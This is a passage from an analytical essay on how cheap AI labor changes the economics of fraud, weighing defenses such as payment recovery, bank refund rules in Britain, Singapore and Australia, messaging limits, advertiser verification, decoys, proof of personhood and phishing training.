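Sundriyal and colleagues can't tell whether AI has little to offer launderers or launderers are slow to adopt it. The first mention of AI in the laundering community came 27 months after ChatGPT's release, so slow adoption is plausible. They expect that if AI becomes important in the later stages of fraud, it will appear in laundering first. Their method also counts only people who talk about AI, so it could miss launderers who use chatbots to write to their mules and have no reason to mention it.

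Both studies cover little professional fraud, because the managers of a scam compound don't need to ask strangers on an open forum how to use ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that closed groups and larger operations may behave differently. So while the studies are good evidence that AI has not turned most amateurs into capable hackers, they are much weaker evidence about the gangs that take the most money from individuals.

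### Whether to control the models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the Netflix study, and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical for a different reason. They expect people to misuse AI but doubt that restricting models is the best response. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades and that society can handle its risks much as it handles the risks of other technologies.

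*AI safety is not a model property* points out that the same persuasive email can serve marketing or phishing. A model that writes it hasn't broken any rule, so training models when to refuse can't solve the problem. The paper concludes that defenses belong mainly downstream, where attackers use what the model produces. For a phishing email, that could be the recipient's inbox or her bank. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands "brittle" because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas downstream defenses are spread across society.

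Their argument about misuse doesn't depend on their forecast of slow economic change, so criminals could adopt AI quickly without proving them wrong. The argument is persuasive for fraud, where AI models' refusals have offered little protection and a criminal can switch to an open-weight model.

This argument is less persuasive for fake nude images, because the picture itself does the harm and a tool can often recognize the request. The number of these images on X fell as soon as Grok's maker restricted the feature. Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards in AI models added enough trouble to keep some abuses from growing, even though determined users got around them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such safeguards can slow casual misusers, and casual misusers matter most for this harm.

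### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can watch accounts that forum researchers never see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and hacking. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes another report, on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to build attack tools, such as malware.

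This evidence and the forum research describe different people, so they don't necessarily conflict. Most beginners may gain little from AI while a few capable criminals gain a great deal. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because they were doing something malicious, so they can't be used to estimate how many criminals use AI successfully. CyberScoop quotes the company's warning that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples.

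A few capable criminals can do a lot of harm if each of them no longer needs a team. The extortionist who used Claude Code would not have changed the averages in studies of criminal forums. Anthropic also described a romance scam bot in its 2025 report, and OpenAI's 2026 account of the network in Cambodia showed ordinary fraud workers using ChatGPT throughout the business. These cases come from professional fraud, where the forum studies are least informative, and they confirm that gangs there regularly use AI. They can't show how many victims would have escaped if a person had still had to do the work.

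## Slowing and reversing payments

Payment controls act on the money, so they can stop a fraud even when the victim believes the message. A delayed transfer gives someone time to notice the fraud, and a freeze on the receiving account allows money already sent to be recovered. Both measures reduce what an attacker earns from each victim he deceives, however convincing his software's messages are. These controls do nothing against harassment or extremist recruitment.

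### What a lower gain can offset

In Herley's model, the threshold for attacking everyone depends only on C/G, the ratio of the attacker's cost per attempt to his gain. Halving the gain therefore protects people as much as doubling the cost. If the cost falls by a factor of k, payment controls have to remove a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gain to offset it.

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team works with banks to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it on. Security Point Break (2026) reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million, or 58 percent. If a fraudster kept only 42 percent of his takings every time, C/G would rise by a factor of about 2.4. If AI also made each attempt 100 times cheaper, C/G would still be about 42 times lower than before. The recovery rate would have to reach 99 percent to offset the hundredfold fall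 in cost.

The earlier example of a fraud that nets $2,000, in a population with 1,000 viable targets, shows how this affects the number of victims.

| | $20 an attempt | 20 cents an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recovered | 358 victims | 985 victims |
| 58% recovered | 200 victims | 955 victims |

Cheap labor makes recovering payments a weaker deterrent, though recovery remains just as useful as compensation. When an attempt costs $20, recovering the money makes many people no longer worth approaching, and the number of victims falls by 44 percent. At 20 cents, nearly all the original targets are still worth approaching, and the number of victims falls by only 3 percent. The attacker's profit still drops from $1.84 million to about $712,000, and victims may get much of their money back.

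Most frauds won't become 100 times cheaper, though. In the earlier phishing example, the total cost fell only about 2.5-fold, and recovering about 60 percent of the stolen money would offset that drop.

The recovery rate across all frauds is far lower than 58 percent, because the team sees only a small share of them. The $679 million equals about 3 percent of all the losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The average case involved almost $300,000, so the team mostly handles large transfers. It also seems to have more success within the United States, where the FBI froze $507 million of $833 million, or 61 percent. That implies about 53 percent for the remaining cases, presumably transfers abroad. The FBI says banks can freeze a victim's money only if the complaint meets reporting criteria, and its guidance tells victims to contact their bank as soon as they recognize the fraud. Someone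 who has been sending money to a fake trading site for two months will usually be too late to recover most of it.

### Three national approaches

Britain, Singapore and Australia have each tried a different way of stopping these payments or sharing their cost.

| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Banks must refund people tricked into sending money | Police can block a likely victim's account | Banks, telecoms companies and online platforms must act against scams |
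| Start | October 2024 | July 2025 | Most duties on March 31, 2027 |
| Who bears the loss | The two banks, half each, within limits | The victim, for money already sent | Mostly the victim for now; later, firms may owe compensation |
| Losses before | £181 per £1 million transferred (April to December 2023) | S$500 million (first half of 2025) | A$3.1 billion (2022) |
| Latest losses | £116 per £1 million transferred (year from October 2024) | S$411 million (first half of 2026) | A$2.18 billion (2025), before the duties start |
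| Other possible causes | Controls that banks would have added anyway; fraud moving elsewhere | Blocked phone lines and websites; harsher sentences | Blocked calls and texts |

### Britain: making banks pay

British banks have long had to refund customers for payments they did not authorize. Refunds for authorized push payment (APP) scams, in which a customer is tricked into making the transfer herself, used to depend on a voluntary code. Since October 2024, the customer's bank has normally had to repay her within five business days, and the bank that received the money has had to cover half. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so this gave them a new reason to look for money mules among their customers.

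Refunding a victim takes no money from the fraudster. Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain has built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system." Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), written for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that sending banks recovered only 16 percent of the money in refundable claims, which raises C/G by a factor of just 1.2.

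She overlooks how the refunds changed what banks do. One firm told Frontier Economics that its new liability led its chief executive to run a review, which resulted in new fraud-detection models and a system for holding risky payments. Market-wide losses to these scams were about 21 percent, or £73 million, lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by between 52 and 94 percent, while none of the five that had received the least cut its rate by more than 23 percent.

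This pattern fits the idea that liability changed the banks' behavior, but doesn't prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next, even when the law doesn't change. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Still, a drop of more than half at all five firms seems too large to be only a return to normal, and the firms said the rule had prompted much of their spending.

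The evaluation provides much less evidence about romance-baiting. To keep the comparison fair, it counted only losses that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take an average of 18 months to come to light. The rule's effect is therefore least certain for the frauds that need the most conversation.

Banks refunded 65 percent of losses to these scams, up from 54 percent. PSR (2026) gives a figure of 88 percent for the 18 months to March 2026, because it leaves out claims that the refund rule doesn't cover. The rule excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers abroad and most transfers between a person's own accounts. It also caps the compulsory refund at £85,000. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator first planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks raised concerns. More than 99 percent of refundable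 claims still fall below the lower cap. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) says the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because so many losses still go unrefunded.

Banks worried that customers who expect a refund would become careless, or would invent scams to collect one. A bank can refuse a customer who took too little care and can deduct up to £100 from a refund, but not if the customer's vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims for carelessness, but this doesn't show that customers are careful, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use. A January 2025 survey offers better evidence. Only 24 percent of consumers had heard of the policy, and people can't become careless because of a rule they don't know about. This evidence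 will weaken as more people learn about the rule. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5 percent of the total value, though some firms suspect there are more that they can't prove.

Stronger controls also inconvenience honest customers when a bank holds up a legitimate transfer. Because fraud is rare, the bank has the same problem with false positives as Herley's attacker. At £116 of fraud per £1 million, about one pound in 8,600 goes to a fraudster. If a bank's screening made fraud 50 times more common among the payments it held than among payments in general, it would still hold about £170 of legitimate payments for every £1 of fraud.

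The burden of extra checks seems tolerable so far. Banks have aimed most of them at riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or foreign accounts, and the use of Britain's instant transfer system has kept growing. But a call to check a payment is less useful when the customer trusts the scammer more than the bank. Some banks now have specialist teams for what they call "breaking the spell" in these cases.

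### Singapore: blocking the victim's account

Some people keep sending money even after the police have told them it is going to a criminal. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act lets the police order banks to block such a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. Officers first consider whether the person has already sent the scammer money and is still in contact with them, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025). An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times. Supporters of the law cited the case of a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover, according to The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams*.

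The police have rarely used this power. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports 12 orders by mid-February 2026. These can't explain much of the fall in losses, which was almost S$90 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. To account for all of it, each order would have had to prevent about S$7.5 million in losses. The number of scams had also started falling before the law took effect.

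The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) lists many other measures. In the first half of 2026, the police cut off 47,500 phone lines linked to scams, and the government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation. Since December 2025, courts have been able to sentence scammers to caning. The police also estimate that they and their partners prevented at least S$127 million in losses by intervening with victims, though nobody can be sure how much the victims would have sent. The power to block an account may have made some of them listen, even if the police never used it.

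An order overrides an adult's decision about her own money. Its defenders can reply that she never decided to give her savings to a criminal, because she thinks she is helping someone she loves. That is a good reply if the police are right about the facts, but if they are wrong, they may block a real gift or a risky but honest investment. Officials who find a choice foolish may also be too quick to think someone has been deceived.

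The law limits this danger by making the order a last resort and letting people withdraw money for living expenses. Ten of the 12 people asked for such withdrawals, and the police approved them. But having to ask the police for grocery money is a real loss of independence. An order that let small payments through automatically would intrude less, but the banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritize it.

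Two of the orders ended only because they reached the legal maximum of about six months. Cheap AI labor makes that time limit a bigger weakness. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, a scammer who paid someone to write to the victim for half an hour a day would spend about $200 over six months and might get nothing in return. Software could keep the relationship going for much less. Shorter delays would also cost an attacker little if his software could keep the victim company while she waits.

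### Australia: duties for platforms as well as banks

Many scams start on a social network or with a text message, before any bank is involved. In Britain, some people told Frontier Economics that the refund rule neglects the companies where this first contact happens. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, covers telecoms companies and digital platforms as well as banks. ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* says all three will have to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. A firm that breaks its duties could face a penalty of up to A$50 million per violation, according to Gilbert + Tobin, and victims will be able to sue for damages.

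It is too early to judge the results because most of the duties haven't started. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) shows that losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, then rose 7.8 percent in 2025. Blocking unwanted contact probably explains part of the earlier fall. Telecoms companies blocked about 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025, and reports of scams that began with a phone call were 74 percent below their 2021 level. Losses reported to Scamwatch, one of the country's reporting services, were 17 percent lower in early 2026 than a year before (National Anti-Scam Centre, *Thousands of scam websites taken down*). Any continued fall after March 2027 won't necessarily be due to the new duties.

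The government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026). This would help many people, because the median loss reported to Scamwatch in 2025 was A$400. But it would cover no more than 38 percent of the total money lost that year, even if every one of the about 275,000 reports Australians made of losing money led to a payment of A$3,000.

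False claims are a bigger worry here than in Britain, because a victim with a verified loss would get the money without a full investigation. Someone could send A$2,900 to a friend and report a scam. The Australian Banking Association's *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) says the rules should make the country less attractive to scammers, not more. Limiting how often one person can claim and checking the account that received the money would reduce the risk without making most victims wait.

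Larger claims will take longer. Victims will be able to bring them to the financial complaints authority from March 2027, according to *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026). If compensation depends on showing that a firm failed in its duties, a victim whose bank, phone company and social network all blame one another may find it much harder to get than a refund in Britain.

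### Cryptocurrency, gold and payments abroad

Fraudsters can respond to stricter banks by asking victims to pay another way. In Britain, losses to APP scams that sent money abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then almost tripled from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. The refund rule doesn't cover these payments. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, that increase cancels out more than half of the £73 million reduction. The policies would then have cost more than they measurably saved, because they cost payment firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits are probably larger than the costs, because fraud would likely have grown without the rule and some of the reduction hasn't shown up in the data yet.

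The British evidence on cryptocurrency is harder to interpret. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they were rising well before the rule took effect. Most of these payments are already included in the overall figures, so subtracting them from the £73 million would count them twice.

Cryptocurrency suits fraudsters because payments are difficult to trace and nobody can simply reverse them. In the first half of 2026, Singapore police froze about S$90 million in ordinary money, or 26 percent of what victims lost in that form, and S$8 million in cryptocurrency, or about 12 percent. In the United States, cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total. A bank can often intervene when a customer first sends money to an exchange. But British banks don't have to refund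 that payment, so they have less reason to stop it.

Fraud doesn't always move to cryptocurrency when banks become stricter. In Singapore, crypto fraud losses fell by 43 percent in a year, more than twice as fast as fraud losses overall. The police credit public education and a new tracing team, among other measures. But their figure excludes people who sent money from a bank account to a fake crypto platform, so some of this fraud may be counted elsewhere.

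Singapore's police also report that victims still hand over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. The FBI counted about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold or cash, with losses of $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. A courier has to travel to the victim's home and risk arrest, which software can't do for him. When stricter banks push fraudsters toward couriers, the fraud again requires some of the labor that AI had removed. Sending a courier is still worthwhile to steal $430,000, but hardly to steal $800.

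Because crypto payments are hard to recover, the FBI also tries to reach victims while they still have money left. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of crypto investment fraud, and 78 percent of them didn't know they were being scammed, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The FBI estimates that this saved them more than $225 million, or about $60,000 each. One man was about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement plan. These warnings reduce the attacker's gain even if the money already sent is gone, and they reduce it most in romance-baiting, where the biggest deposits tend to come last.

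### Freezing accounts and going after launderers

Police can also freeze the accounts that fraudsters use to move money. In one operation in the first half of 2026, ten jurisdictions, including Singapore, Malaysia and Canada, froze more than 101,000 bank accounts and seized about S$207 million. That is only about S$2,000 per account, probably because money mules pass the money on quickly. If AI makes recruiting mules cheap, gangs can replace frozen accounts more easily.

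Sharing information may help banks find mule accounts sooner. In a Singapore trial, the police gave several banks a list of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported, so a gang could lose at least two accounts for each one reported.

Sanctions bar banks and exchanges from dealing with a named laundering network, and seizures take the money it holds. Both make laundering riskier, so launderers should charge more. If a launderer's fee rises from 10 to 40 percent of the stolen money, the fraudster's share falls from 90 to 60 percent, which raises C/G by a factor of only 1.5. Even a 90 percent fee would raise it only ninefold, too little to offset a hundredfold fall in the cost of an attempt.

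But the formula assumes that a fraudster can always find a launderer at some price, and password thieves could not always find enough money mules. If laundering capacity still limits how much fraudsters can steal, closing a laundering network prevents losses equal to the amount it would have moved, until another network replaces it.

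## Making it costly to contact strangers

Recovering stolen money reduces what an attacker gains from a success. Defenders can also make each attempt more expensive, which replaces some of what attackers used to spend on labor. Most such measures also burden honest people who write to strangers, such as a student asking about a room to rent.

### Paying with computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to do a small computation for each email. In hashcash, a later scheme by Adam Back, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and runs them through a function that produces a random-looking string. It keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. This takes many tries, but the recipient's computer can check the answer in one. Someone who writes a few emails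 a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would need many more machines.

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and that advertisers might pay as much as 0.1 cents per email if spam became scarcer. To make spam unprofitable at that price, the puzzle had to limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. But an honest user's machine might be four times slower than a spammer's, so the same puzzle would limit it to about 500 a day, only eight times the average.

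Spammers can also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for them. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, by requiring a puzzle that takes 346 seconds for each message. The average legitimate sender's computer would then spend almost six hours a day on puzzles.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have stopped 0.6 to 1.6 percent of customers from sending some of their usual email. The equivalent hourly limits would have affected 5 to 13 percent, because many people send several emails at once after switching on a computer. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email couldn't stop spammers without also stopping too many honest senders.

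Puzzles would do even less against AI-assisted fraud. At the 2004 price of $1 a day, 346 seconds of computing costs 0.4 cents. That would have ruined spammers who charged 0.005 cents a message, but the AI-personalized emails at TU Braunschweig already cost 3 cents each. Adding $2 to the cost of a message would take two days of computing at the 2004 price, and longer now that computing is cheaper.

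Back objected that people could exempt senders they knew from solving a puzzle. Laurie (2004, section 3) replied that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring a puzzle only for email that a spam filter finds suspicious. That works only if the filter flags the attacker's email, and the filter at TU Braunschweig missed nearly all the phishing emails in the experiment. Back's idea looks better today, since most honest messages go to people who already know the sender.

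### What a $2 charge would do

A service could also charge money, say $2 for every unanswered approach to a stranger. In the earlier example of a $2,000 fraud with 1,000 viable targets in a population of a million, this would raise the cost of a failed attempt from 20 cents to $2.20. The table compares this with the original cost of $20.

| | 20 cents | 20 cents plus the $2 charge | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
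| Density above which attacking everyone pays | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 101 |
| Non-viable people approached | 642,000 (64%) | 169,000 (17%) | 14,800 (1.5%) |
| Viable people approached | 985 | 803 | 358 |
| Attacker's profit | $1.84 million | $1.23 million | $421,000 |

With the charge, an attacker who approached everyone would lose about $198,000, so he has to choose his targets again. He first drops the people least likely to pay, so a modest charge mainly spares people who would not have lost money anyway. The number of people he bothers for nothing falls by 74 percent, but the number of victims falls by only 18 percent.

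The charge would have to be $19.80 to bring the number of victims back down to 358. A student who wrote to ten landlords and heard back from two would then owe about $158, compared with $16 at the lower rate.

The calculation also assumes that people who won't pay don't reply. But many would answer a text that seems meant for someone else, if only to say that the sender has the wrong number, and each such reply would save the fraudster $2 under this charge.

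The same charge would deter phishing much more, because each email earns little and the victim clicks instead of replying. At the 10.4 percent click rate from TU Braunschweig, a $2 charge would make an AI-personalized email unprofitable unless a click was worth more than about $19.50. If a click is worth $3.20, the middle estimate by Heiding and colleagues, a charge of about 30 cents would be enough to make the email unprofitable. But if a phisher sends the emails from a stolen account, the account's owner pays the charge.

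### Limits on new conversations

Messaging services have mostly chosen limits over fees. In October 2025, WhatsApp announced that it would test a monthly cap on messages to people who hadn't replied, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025). It didn't disclose the cap. 9to5Mac relays an example in which someone sends three messages to a person they met at a conference, and all three count toward the cap unless the person replies.

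*¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*, an article in the Colombian newspaper El Pilón, reports that a year later some users could start only 150 new chats a month. Existing chats don't count. Few people start five new chats a day, which is what the limit allows on average, so it should bother far fewer honest users than a puzzle on every message would. None of these reports includes an estimate of how much fraud the limits have prevented.

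An attacker can get around such a limit by using more accounts, so its effect depends on what an account costs. If an account costs A and he can contact n strangers before it reaches its limit or the service closes it, each approach costs him an extra

A/n.

With a limit of 150 approaches per account, a $2 account adds 1.3 cents to each approach. To add $2 to each approach, the service could charge $300 per account, or charge $20 and close the account after ten approaches. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the captive who targeted some 50,000 people in a month, would have needed 334 accounts under the 150-approach limit.

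WhatsApp has made it harder for businesses to split the work among accounts. Since October 2025, all the phone numbers in one business portfolio have shared a single messaging limit, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025). A new portfolio starts with a limit of 250, which can rise to 2,000, 10,000 and eventually unlimited messaging if the business sends "high-quality messages" and uses at least half its allowance. This favors established businesses over new ones, whether honest or fraudulent. An attacker therefore has to build up a good record first, though software may be able to do this for him.

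Stolen accounts are a bigger weakness, because limits on contacting strangers don't apply to messages between friends, and the friends already trust the account's owner. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints their investigation of Meta, describes a Canadian air force recruiter who lost control of her Facebook account. The hijacker advertised a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends, and a former colleague lost C$40,000. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. By the time the company took it offline, at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

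WhatsApp is also testing a stronger version of an optional barrier, according to Qureshi's *WhatsApp is Making it Harder for Strangers to Message You on iPhone* (2026). People who use a username instead of giving out their phone number could set a six-character key, which a stranger would need in addition to the username before sending a first message. The change would raise the number of possible keys from 10,000 to as many as 1.3 billion, according to InternetUA's *WhatsApp посилить захист від спаму* (2026). But anyone who has the user's phone number can still write without a key, so this does little for people whose numbers are already in a fraudster's database. It also doesn't suit a landlord or journalist who wants to hear from strangers.

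All these limits matter only to attackers who need many targets. A stalker with one victim would never reach a limit of 150.

### Checking who advertises

Fraudsters who advertise can wait for interested people to write to them instead of writing to strangers. In 2024 Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). They calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying the order, and Meta complied.

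Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96 percent and of ads impersonating someone by 94 percent. The ministry was also scanning ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public, so identity verification can't account for the whole reduction. Internal Meta documents seen by Reuters put the immediate effect of verification in Taiwan and Singapore at up to 29 percent fewer scam ads. That figure is probably a better estimate of what identity checks do alone, though it is the highest Meta measured and excludes any later effect.

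The reduction was smaller worldwide. When an advertiser couldn't show an ad in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Much of the revenue moved with the ads, and according to one document, the harm would too. Taiwan protected its residents partly by exposing people elsewhere to more of these ads, which is a good argument for applying such checks everywhere.

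Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and that it could also lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss could reach about $7.9 billion a year, far more than the cost of verification. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside stronger tools. Google says it has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers.

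Verifying an advertiser adds almost nothing to the cost of reaching each person. One vendor quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, or a tenth of a cent per person at $20 if an ad reaches 20,000 people. Verification works mainly by making bans last, because without it a fraudster whose account Meta closes can open another.

An attacker can also rent an advertising account. Horwitz tested this in November 2025 with ads that promised a 10 percent weekly return (Taipei Times, 2025). Three advertising agencies gave him access to accounts even though he told them he wouldn't follow Meta's rules. Each charged a signup fee of $30 or less and a share of his spending. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought in over three dozen inquiries. If he spent the full $300 he had planned, each inquiry cost about $8 in advertising, which is very little for a fraud that nets $2,000. But Meta's system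 blocked him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, so verification did stop him there.

Meta has also tried something close to a charge per target. It bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95 percent certain of fraud, according to documents described on the Pulitzer Prizes page. Suspicious advertisers below that level have to pay more to show their ads. The spokesman said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue declined slightly. Mowshowitz prefers this kind of friction because somebody receives the fee. Here, though, Meta both receives the fee and decides whether the ad stays up, so it has a reason to keep a suspected fraudster as a customer.

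### Decoys that never pay

Volunteers known as scam-baiters pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time. Herley suggested using this as a deliberate defense, by adding plausible targets who never pay. In his model, a tenfold fall in the density of viable targets can cut the share of the population that falls victim 45-fold, or 3,500-fold if viable targets are already extremely rare.

These figures exaggerate what decoys can do. Each includes a factor of ten that comes from having a tenth as many viable targets in the population, but decoys don't remove any real targets. Decoys would therefore reduce the number of victims about 4.5-fold in the first case and 350-fold in the second. Both cases also assume that a success brings in only 20 times what a failure costs. In the $2,000 fraud, that ratio is 100 when an attempt costs $20 and 10,000 when it costs 20 cents.

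Suppose someone adds 50,000 decoys to the example's population of a million, and the attacker can't tell them from viable targets. If each attempt costs $20, the number of victims falls from 358 to 227. If each costs 20 cents, the number stays at 985. To make the fraud unprofitable, decoys would have to outnumber viable targets by a ratio of G/C, which is 100 to 1 at $20 and 10,000 to 1 at 20 cents.

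Defenders can automate their side too. If a decoy conversation costs them 20 cents and the scammer relies on human labor, defenders can make the fraud unprofitable by spending $20 on 100 conversations for every viable target. If the scammer's software also costs 20 cents per conversation, defenders need 10,000 conversations per viable target. These cost $2,000, as much as the fraud would have taken. AI decoys are therefore good value against human scammers but poor value against equally cheap software, unless the fraudsters soon give up.

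Decoys could still waste the time of the specialists who extract the money in scam compounds, leaving them less time for real victims. A decoy would have to keep the specialists interested without depositing any money, and they would presumably learn to drop such targets quickly.

The information a decoy collects may be more valuable than the time it wastes. A fraudster who wants payment has to say where to send it, which gives a bank an account to freeze. A decoy can also report the account that contacted it. If one in ten of the people an account contacts is a decoy, and the service closes the account at the first report, the account will last for ten approaches on average. At $20 per account, that adds $2 to the cost of each approach, however cheap the scammer's labor has become. If only one in 100 is a decoy, it adds 20 cents.

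Honest strangers would also encounter the decoys. A lonely man on a dating site might spend an evening writing to a decoy, and he would lose his account if it wrongly flagged him as a fraudster.

### Proving that a person owns the account

Limits, bans and decoys work better if an attacker can't easily get another account. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on that service. It might rely on a passport or an iris scan, and it doesn't have to reveal the person's name to the service. In 2022 Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers, which sent millions of messages a week to charm Facebook users out of their money. Under a strict rule of one account per person, whoever ran the network would have needed at least 100,000 real people.

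Such a proof shows only that a person opened the account. Software can still write the messages, and people can sell or rent out their accounts, much as money mules lend their bank accounts. But if a ban applied to the person, not just the account, each recruit would be useful only until they were banned. Fraudsters might then run short of accounts, as password thieves once ran short of mules.

Scam compounds already hold many real people captive. A gang could make its captives pass the checks, which would give it a reason to keep them even after software had taken over the typing. A limit on new conversations would reduce what the gang gained from this. If each person had one account and could start 150 new chats a month, the division of about 300 people in Myanmar could contact about 45,000 strangers a month, fewer than Koorimannil contacted alone.

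Limiting each person to one account per platform would help less against a harasser. James Florence used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, an average of about two on each. The limit would still have left him with almost 30 accounts, though he couldn't have replaced them once they were closed.

The burden would fall on people who have good reasons to hide who they are. Cryptography can let a website confirm that someone has a valid credential, and hasn't used it there before, without learning their name. But someone has to issue the credential. If the government does, officials could stop a dissident from opening an account by refusing or canceling her credential. If the issuer or the website keeps records that link accounts to identity documents, a leak or a court order could expose her.

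People without identity documents would have trouble getting a credential. A refugee might lose access to the service he uses to look for his relatives or for work. An iris scan doesn't require documents, but he would have to reach a scanner and trust whoever ran it, and he couldn't change his iris pattern if the data leaked.

Even people with identity papers would lose the option of a second account on a site, so the woman who asks about her drinking couldn't use a separate name for that subject.

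A service could reduce these burdens by asking for proof only from people who want to contact many strangers. Suppose an anonymous account could start ten new conversations a month and a verified one could start 150. Most people would never need to verify, while an unverified attacker who wanted to reach 50,000 strangers in a month would need 5,000 accounts. At $2 each, the accounts would add 20 cents to each approach, doubling the cost in the example. The rule would still deter few attackers unless accounts became more expensive or the service closed them sooner. The dissident could stay anonymous, but she would have to reach a wider audience through public posts instead of private messages.

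## Recognizing attacks, and protections that do not need to

Most everyday defenses work only if someone or something recognizes the attack, such as an employee who distrusts an email, a filter that blocks it, or an AI company that notices what a customer is doing. Cheap AI labor makes recognition harder, because software can make each message look ordinary and send a different one when the first fails. A few protections, such as passkeys, work even when everyone is fooled. A limit on new conversations also slows a fraudster down even if nobody suspects him.

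### Training people to notice

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital sent ten different fake emails. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, people who clicked saw some form of training, while in the control group they saw only an error message.

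On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 1.82 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Employees also had to take a general security course every year, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

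The effect is small partly because only people who click see the training. The typical email fooled about 10 percent of recipients, so most employees learned nothing from it, though 56 percent clicked on at least one email during the study. Those who saw a training page rarely read it, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. The 1.7 points are an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who never saw a page, so training may do more for those who read it.

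Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who started one and gave up. Those who finished may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished an ordinary page of text did no better afterwards. But the interactive lessons took more effort and fewer people finished them, so they may have selected more strongly for careful people.

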